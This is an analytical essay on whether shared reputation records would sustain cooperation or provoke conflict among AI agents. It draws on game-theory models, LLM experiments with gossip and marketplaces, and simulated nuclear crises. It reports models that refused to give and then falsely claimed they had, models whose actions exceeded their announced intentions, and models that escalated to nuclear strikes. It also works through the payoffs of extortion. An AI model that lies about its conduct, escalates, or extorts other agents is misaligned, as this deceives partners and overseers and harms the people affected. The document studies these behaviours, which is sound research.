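Timing probably explains much of this. Partners lacked a history only in the first round, before anyone had cheated. By the time a partner had a record, the model had often met or read about defectors and had reason to expect more defection. A cooperator in round six may therefore have received less trust than a stranger in round one, even if its good record helped. In Bolton and colleagues' study, buyers also became warier of honest sellers after someone else had cheated them.

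The models' stated reasons fit this explanation. When Tewolde and colleagues had another model classify them, uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of decisions in these runs, and reciprocity appeared in none. A fairer test of the value of a good record would add a newcomer in a later round.

The models punished cheating, defecting 80–100% of the time against a partner who had just defected. But a record deters cheating only if partners treat players with good records noticeably better than those with bad ones. In this prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains a player 1 point and a partner's cooperation is worth 2. If the next partner looks only at the last round, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises that partner's chance of cooperating by at least 62.5 percentage points. Players who are wary even of cooperators may not treat them that much better than defectors.

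### Agents that gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents one another's opinions instead of raw histories. Nine agents running the same model played a donation game, in which a donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. No pair met twice. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read all earlier messages.

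The prompts described the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They also said that the game would never end, and set a discount factor of 0.99. In other runs, recipients could post only a 0 or a 1. The table shows how often donors gave:

| | No messages | Gossip | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
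| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |

Each figure averages only five runs, and the results for the last three models varied a lot between runs.

The best evidence that records changed the incentives comes from DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini. When the agents knew which round would be the last, defection was the only equilibrium, and these two models gave 0% and 2% of the time despite the gossip. GPT-4o mini still gave 96% of the time, so its giving is weak evidence about the effect of records. In theory, cooperation in this game requires a discount factor of at least 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini almost never gave at 0.1, but they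 gave 80% and 97% of the time at 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues also built a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which sellers chose the quality of their goods and buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With o4-mini, sellers already chose high quality 82% of the time without reviews. Reviews hardly changed that, but they raised the share of buyers choosing the more expensive product from 27% to 72%.

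### Cheats, colluders and self-promoters

When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and posted nothing, the other agents gave it less and less as its defections and critical reports about it accumulated.

They also tried two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and posted false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they checked the messages against their own experience. But this comparison doesn't measure how much the false complaints reduced cooperation among the ordinary agents. Real agents may also face many more liars, as on the blockchain registries described earlier.

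Letting donors also post an account of their own conduct did more damage. Giving fell from 94% to 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% for Kimi-K2 and from 69% to zero for Qwen3-235B. These models often refused to give and then claimed they had. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still gave every time and reported it honestly. Zhu and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of robustness, but cooperation largely collapsed for three of the eight models, which is a bad sign for markets where sellers describe themselves.

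### Is cooperation impossible without gossip?

Zhu and colleagues state that if only the donor and recipient see what happened, universal defection is the only equilibrium, even in a game that never ends. They mean a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which strategies remain best responses after any history. Their claim seems to contradict Kandori's result on contagion.

The proof assumes that other agents respond only to public information. Under that assumption, Ann loses nothing by refusing to give to Bob, since nobody else sees it and she will never meet him again. But Bob may respond by refusing Carol, who may later meet Ann and refuse her. The rule against repeat meetings doesn't prevent this, because Ann and Carol have never met before. The proof leaves out these chains of refusals, which are how contagion works.

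The claim holds in the setting of Milgrom and colleagues, where a trader's conduct can't affect his future partners even indirectly. It would also hold if the agents knew there were only nine of them. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so a game in which no pair meets twice can last at most 36 encounters. The agents would have no reason to cooperate in the last encounter, therefore none in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Gossip couldn't sustain cooperation in that case either, but according to the models' prompts, the game would continue indefinitely.

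Six of the eight models never gave anything when there was no gossip. Their behavior resembles the low cooperation among Duffy and Ochs's randomly matched students, but it doesn't show that cooperation was impossible.

### Why did the two studies disagree?

The two studies had very different stakes and discount factors. In the gossip study, a player who refuses to give saves 1 point but loses about 200 if the refusal ends all later cooperation. In the other study's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats gains 1 point but loses about 2 if partners punish the cheating for the three rounds it stays on record.

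But that is unlikely to be the main reason. At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent loses only about 3 points by refusing to give, and o4-mini still gave 97% of the time.

The mix of players probably matters more. Each population in the gossip study ran on a single model, so every agent dealt with others that reasoned much as it did. Tewolde and colleagues mixed their models, including GPT-4o, which sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable. Duffy and Xie's subjects cooperated when they knew the other players would follow the contagion strategy, and playing with copies of itself may give a capable model similar assurance. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, the payoff with fixed partners rose from 0.59 to 0.99. They could not run this simulation for the games with records.

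Agents that received gossip were usually told whether the donor had behaved well. But the raw histories listed moves under neutral names such as A0 and A1, so each model had to work out for itself what counted as cheating and how to respond.

The tests with 0s and 1s suggest that agents' agreement on what a message means matters more than how detailed it is. When the agents agreed that 1 meant approval, four of the eight models gave at least as often as they did with full gossip. Without that agreement, o4-mini's rate of giving fell to 20%, although recipients could choose from the same two digits. A simple label that follows a common rule, as in Kandori's model, may therefore help language models more than a longer history. Tewolde and colleagues left such labels for future work.

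The game and the prompts made some difference too. In a prisoner's dilemma where both sides chose simultaneously, gossip again brought cooperation to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, but only to 17% for Llama 4 Maverick. The main gossip prompts also explained how to check whether a single deviation would leave an agent better off. Without that explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still gave every time in the donation game, but Llama 4 Maverick's rate of giving fell from 94% to 58%. Neither study tested its own models in the other's format, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

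### Other designs and newer models

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes ran an earlier version of the donation game in which later agents inherited strategies from successful earlier ones. Cooperation could emerge, but according to Zhu and colleagues it depended on favourable starting conditions. The game also had a fixed end, so purely self-interested players had no reason to cooperate. Each model played only with copies of itself.

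In RepuNet, which Ren and co-authors proposed in 2025, agents update reputation scores after encounters and gossip, then use them to decide which connections to keep. Cutting a connection is closer to refusing a deal than to defecting, and this kind of punishment requires less information in the record. But RepuNet included altruistic agents from the start, which makes it harder to tell how much of the cooperation came from the scores.

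The models used in both of the main studies have since been replaced by newer ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the slightly later Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. They described each model's partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, then had the model play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a script. The models' choices depended mainly on how the partner played and on its stated reputation. Because a script can't change its play to protect its reputation, this shows that the models act on a label, but not that labels improve anyone's conduct.

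Stronger models will not necessarily cooperate more. In the gossip study, reasoning models generally followed the incentives more closely, so they tended to defect when records gave them no reason to cooperate. If newer models do the same, a badly designed record may sustain even less cooperation among them than among the models in these tests.

### What agents do in real markets

Agent marketplaces now produce a lot of data, but most of it is about payments rather than conduct. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected data on 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets an agent pay for an online service as part of its request. Between late March and late August 2026, about 163,000 buyers paid 50,000 providers a total of $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

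Few buyers leave ratings, so Ramji and colleagues use the payments themselves as the record. To advise a buyer, their system starts with the providers she already pays, finds other buyers who pay them too, and looks at where else those buyers spend money. A fraudster can cheaply send payments between his own accounts, but to influence the advice he has to pay providers the buyer already uses.

In tests on 813 buyers, the top provider under one version of the rating was the one the buyer tried next 23.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. Manipulating the new rating cost a simulated fraudster about 20% of what the buyer had spent, compared with 0.9% for a simpler method that counts shared customers.

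This kind of record helps buyers choose, but the study doesn't measure whether it makes providers behave better. It also predicts whom a buyer will pay next, which is only a rough guide to who does good work.

The explicit ratings that exist look unreliable. On BNB Smart Chain, just 76 reviewers wrote all the feedback in the ERC-8004 registry. Xiong and colleagues also found no significant correlation between an agent's scores on different blockchains. If the scores measured the quality of the agent's work, we would expect them to agree at least roughly.

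Agents may rely on partners they already know instead of shared records. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market where agents hire one another and can underpay, pairs of agents traded back and forth far more often than expected by chance. An agent's payment history as an employer was strongly correlated with its final wealth. Good payers may have attracted better workers, or richer agents may have found it easier to pay.

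On x402, a buyer can try an unknown provider for a cent and leave if the result is poor. Agents may have little use for one another's records until they make purchases that are expensive to get wrong.

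## Would shared records of confrontations deter conflict between AI agents or provoke it?

A merchant with a record of cheating loses business because people who hear about it avoid him, but an AI agent with a record of fighting may benefit because others who hear about it avoid a fight. Suppose one agent threatens to overload another's server unless the second agent hands over some computing time. If the second agent has read that the first always carries out its threats, it will probably give in rather than risk the attack.

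A confrontation history is a record of an agent's past threats, demands, concessions and fights. Peaceful agents could use it to avoid doing business with aggressors, but aggressors could also use it to find agents that had given in before.

### Why it can pay to be tough

Economists have studied this problem through price wars. Reinhard Selten described a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each of its markets. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the payoffs in each market:

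| | Chain store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | a (more than 1) | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store shares the market | 0 | b (between 0 and 1) |
| Competitor enters, store starts a price war | −1 | b − 1 |

Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the store can't frighten off later competitors by fighting the first few, even though that seems like a good strategy. When the last competitor enters, the store has nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market. Fighting the second-last competitor therefore gains the store nothing, so it shares the market then too. The same reasoning applies back to the first competitor, so every competitor enters and the store never fights.

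A slight doubt about the store's motives reverses this. Suppose b is 0.5 and competitors think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys price wars. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, only the last three competitors might enter. The earlier ones stay out because even an ordinary store would fight them to pass for one that enjoys price wars. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, all but the last nine still stay out. But if the store shares a market even once, everyone knows that it is an ordinary store, and all later competitors enter.

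Kreps and Wilson also consider a single competitor that keeps coming back and may itself prefer a price war to staying out. Both sides then have a reputation to protect. Whoever gives way first looks weak in every later round, so both may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give up.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach similar results for the chain store and also find that a firm will pay more for a tough reputation the more often it can use it. Tingley and Walter, in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had people play such a game in the laboratory. Players generally built reputations and profited from them, although some ignored the incentive to build one.

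### If the log shows only who fought and who yielded

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A challenger can demand something worth 4 from the agent that holds it. If the holder yields, the challenger gains 4 and the holder loses 4. If they fight, each loses 6 and the holder keeps what it has. The discount factor δ is 0.6.

A holder facing one isolated demand should yield, because it would lose 4 by yielding and 6 by fighting. But if other challengers read that it yielded, and one of them makes a new demand every other period, the holder would lose a total of 4/(1 − 0.6²), or 6.25, by yielding. It would lose only 6 by fighting if this keeps later challengers away, so it fights. Without a shared log, only the original challenger would know that the holder had yielded. If that challenger came back every third period, the holder would lose 5.1 by yielding, so it would still give in.

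The challenger makes a similar calculation when a holder refuses. It can back down, after which nobody will take its threats seriously, or it can fight, lose 6, and collect 4 in each later period from holders who have read about the fight. Those later gains are worth 4 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 6, so a challenger that can make one demand per period breaks even.

With more opportunities, fighting becomes worthwhile. If one fight makes holders yield to all 100 agents of the same operator, the operator gains 600 for a loss of 6. Attaching records to operators gives them a strong reason to prevent cheating, as argued earlier, but it also makes a reputation for toughness far more valuable.

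If a log records only "fought" or "yielded", both sides can have a reason to fight. Their expectations are incompatible, since the holder expects a fight to keep challengers away and the challenger expects it to make holders yield. Two such agents are in the same position as the store and its returning competitor in Kreps and Wilson's model.

Biologists have modelled a record about as simple as this one. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) extends a model by Johnstone in which pairs of animals compete for a resource worth v. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers harm c, which is larger than v. Some animals watch the others, fighting opponents that lost their last contest and giving way to those that won.

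The watchers avoid some dangerous opponents. But their presence gives every animal another reason to fight, because watchers give way to an animal they have just seen win. If v is 75% of c and the animals are unrelated, the model's equations imply that watching raises the share of encounters that end in a fight from 56% to 72%. If watchers make so many mistakes that they are practically guessing, fights are only as common as they would be without watching.

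### When trading partners shun aggressors

Suppose the log also records who made the first threat, and trading partners refuse to deal with unprovoked challengers. A challenger then loses trade worth w per period, starting in the period after its demand. Assume that holders always yield, which makes extortion as tempting as possible.

| | w = 3 | w = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest exclusion that deters a single demand (gain 4) | 5 periods (loss 4.15) | 1 period (loss 4.2) |
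| Gain from making a demand every period | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from continued exclusion | 4.5 | 10.5 |

With w = 3, five periods of exclusion deter an agent considering a single demand. But no length of exclusion deters a habitual extorter, because it takes 4 every period and gives up only 3. To deter it, partners would have to withhold at least 4/0.6, or about 6.7, per period.

Exclusion works better if some holders resist. Suppose a quarter of them fight and the challenger carries out every threat. It then gains an average of only 1.5 per period, or 3.75 in total, so even the loss of 4.5 is enough to deter it.

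*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, describes reputation as "dual-use" because an agent could become known for carrying out threats even at a loss to itself. It adds that this strategy may often be unworkable, since the agent would have to absorb the loss and escape later punishment. In the example, the strategy is unworkable only if the agent has enough trade to lose, and an agent that lives mainly by extortion has little. Large demands can also be worth more than the trade it would lose, so exclusion suits small stakes here too, as in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model. Partners who join a boycott also give up profitable deals and may become the extorter's next targets.

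Mistakes about who started a fight can remove the holder's reason to resist. In the example, the holder loses 6 by fighting and 6.25 by yielding, so fighting is better by only 0.25. If partners mistake the holder for the aggressor and shun it for five periods, it loses another 4.15 when w = 3. Yielding is therefore better if partners make this mistake more than about 6% of the time. If they shun everyone who has fought, the holder will always yield and the challenger will get what it wanted.

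### Do states and people act on past fights?

Governments have often fought partly to look resolute. President Truman defended American intervention in Korea by saying that a failure to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. Several political scientists think such efforts are wasted, and *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) summarises their case. Mercer argued that leaders explain an opponent's retreat by the circumstances of the crisis, so retreating doesn't make the opponent look irresolute. Press studied the European crises of the 1930s and the Cold War, and found no sign that Nazi or American leaders used opponents' records of backing down to predict their behaviour.

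Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that he studied leaders' decisions too late, after crises had begun. By then, leaders have already used their opponent's past conduct to decide whether to start the crisis, and they concentrate on new information, such as troop movements. In 1982 Argentina's leaders expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands, because it had made concessions over Suez and Rhodesia. A study of their discussions after the invasion would have missed this reasoning.

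Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea with data on 2,332 military disputes from 1816 to 2001, including threats and displays of force. They counted a state as having yielded if it gave in without using force.

| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against no yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
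| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |

The second row is the most relevant to a shared record because it concerns states that had no part in the original dispute. They also responded to the concession, though less strongly than the state that had won it. Yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on later territorial challenges. The effect of yielding persisted after a change of leader.

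These are correlations, and a state may yield because of a weakness that would attract challengers anyway. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military capability and for how many disputes a state had recently been in. They also compared the same pairs of states over time, and past yielding still predicted challenges. A purely spurious result is therefore unlikely, but these checks can't rule out temporary causes such as political turmoil at home.

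Crescenzi, in *How Reputation Matters in International Relations*, gives an earlier example of learning from others' experience. In 1812, Tsar Alexander expected Napoleon to invade Russia partly because of how Napoleon had treated other states. According to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, scholars increasingly agree that both states and leaders have reputations, and still disagree mostly about how far those reputations extend. In a War on the Rocks reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, a critic accepts that past conduct probably affects how adversaries see the United States, but denies that America has to intervene in one country to be able to coerce another.

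Concessions to separatists are closer to extortion payments. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's article in War on the Rocks, governments that make them are more likely to face further challenges than governments that hold firm. With ransom, the extorter's record matters too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, is more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data. A log showing that an extorter always keeps its promises would therefore help it collect payment.

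A record of yielding may also make a state more aggressive. Clare and Danilovic, whose work Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite, found that among long-standing rivals, states that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute, apparently to restore their reputations. But acting tough doesn't reliably help. Studies by Huth and his co-authors found that conciliatory states did worse in later dealings with the same opponent, and frequently found that bullies did too.

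Experiments with people suggest that it matters who started the fight. *The value of vengefulness* (Benard 2015) found that people became more aggressive when they could earn a reputation for retaliating, but not when they could earn one for attacking first. A reputation for retaliating also deterred others more effectively. *When Is Retaliation Respected?* (Benard and Doan) found in survey experiments that people gave higher status to those who retaliated, though less if the retaliation was planned in advance, and not to those who started fights. A log that shows who started each fight would thus reward agents more for defending themselves than for attacking, but it could still increase the total amount of fighting.

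Deterrence also depends on how easily a rival can build up its strength. Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, argue that aggression deters opponents when increasing their power to do harm is expensive, but fails to deter aggressive opponents when it is cheap. AI agents may often be able to increase their power cheaply, because an operator can quickly start more copies or rent more computing power.

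### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their memory of the opponent's past actions gave the most weight to recent moves and major betrayals.

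Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. Once a player had used nuclear weapons, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time. Eight of the available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint did not help it in games without a deadline. Its opponents predicted that it would hold back, so they escalated, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these games, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack, which the simulation's accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted from GPT-5.2's record that it would not use nuclear weapons.

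Claude's record misled opponents in a different way. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but its more serious actions went further than announced 60–70% of the time. Opponents could have noticed this pattern in their own memories, but they didn't adapt to it. An average score for honesty would have hidden the difference between Claude's low-stakes behavior and its more serious actions.

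The evidence is thin for Payne's conclusion that high credibility on both sides accelerated conflict. Two copies of Claude, both highly credible, used nuclear weapons against each other by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without using any. Two copies of Gemini, which had little credibility, reached the nuclear level in the first turn. Each pairing played only one game, but the results fit better with Payne's other explanation, that credibility makes conflict worse when players are credibly aggressive.

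The models also cited the risk of looking weak to onlookers. One copy of Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and then chose a large nuclear attack. The game had only two players, so no other rivals were watching, but a shared log would give agents a real audience.

Other simulations had similar results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and co-authors in which language models ran eight countries. The experiment tested five models, and all of them escalated conflicts, even from a neutral start. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and co-authors in which models were considerably more aggressive than national security experts.

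Models told to lead a nuclear power in a crisis may draw on Cold War strategy that an agent bargaining over server time would not use. Newer models have also replaced the ones Payne tested. Because his players remembered only their current opponent, his results can't show what a shared record would add. To find out, an experimenter could run the same disputes with and without access to each side's history with others, and vary whether that history showed who started each confrontation.

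### What should a log of confrontations contain?

The best argument for sharing confrontation histories is that many fights begin with a misjudgement. A challenger that knows a holder will resist can back off, and both avoid a fight. But this works only if past disputes resemble the new one. Argentina's leaders knew that Britain had backed down at Suez and had not used force in Rhodesia, but Britain still sent a task force to the Falklands.

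A log of outcomes alone would probably provoke more conflict than it prevented. It would point challengers to agents that had yielded, and give both sides an audience to perform for. A log of unprovoked threats has a better chance of deterring conflict, provided that aggressors have enough trade to lose. The examples above suggest what it would have to show:

| What the log shows | What could go wrong without it |
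|---|---|
| The operator behind each agent | An operator stages fights between its own agents to make them look tough |
| What each side held or owed beforehand | A creditor that demands repayment looks like an extorter |
| Who made the first threat | Partners shun agents that only defended themselves |
| What was at stake, and any deadline | Partners trust a good record from minor disputes when the stakes are high |
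| What each side threatened and what harm it did | An agent that has made a threat loses nothing more by attacking |
| Evidence for any claim of accident | Aggressors pass off attacks as accidents |
| Compensation, and when the dispute ended | Offenders have no reason to make amends, and old disputes count forever |

Accidents are especially hard to record. In Payne's simulation, actions were sometimes more extreme than a player had chosen, and only that player knew. This happened in 86% of games, and some players planned to exploit the fear it caused. An agent's claim that it acted by accident is therefore not enough evidence. Prompt compensation would be better evidence, because an aggressor that returns what it took and pays for the damage has gained nothing by lying about an accident.

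The log should probably not show the public whether a victim yielded. Partners don't need to know this to shun the aggressor, but other challengers could use it to choose targets. Hiding it would also encourage victims to report aggressors. In Ali and Miller's model, victims keep quiet about cheats to protect their remaining partnerships. A victim of extortion has a further reason to keep quiet if a report would reveal that it gives in to threats.

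Secrecy would stop a holder that fought off a challenger from using the log to warn others. In the example, the holder would then go back to yielding, and only the loss of trade would restrain challengers. The log could let holders publish their own successful defences, but challengers would soon become suspicious of those that published nothing. The original challenger would also still know who had yielded, and could come back or sell the names.
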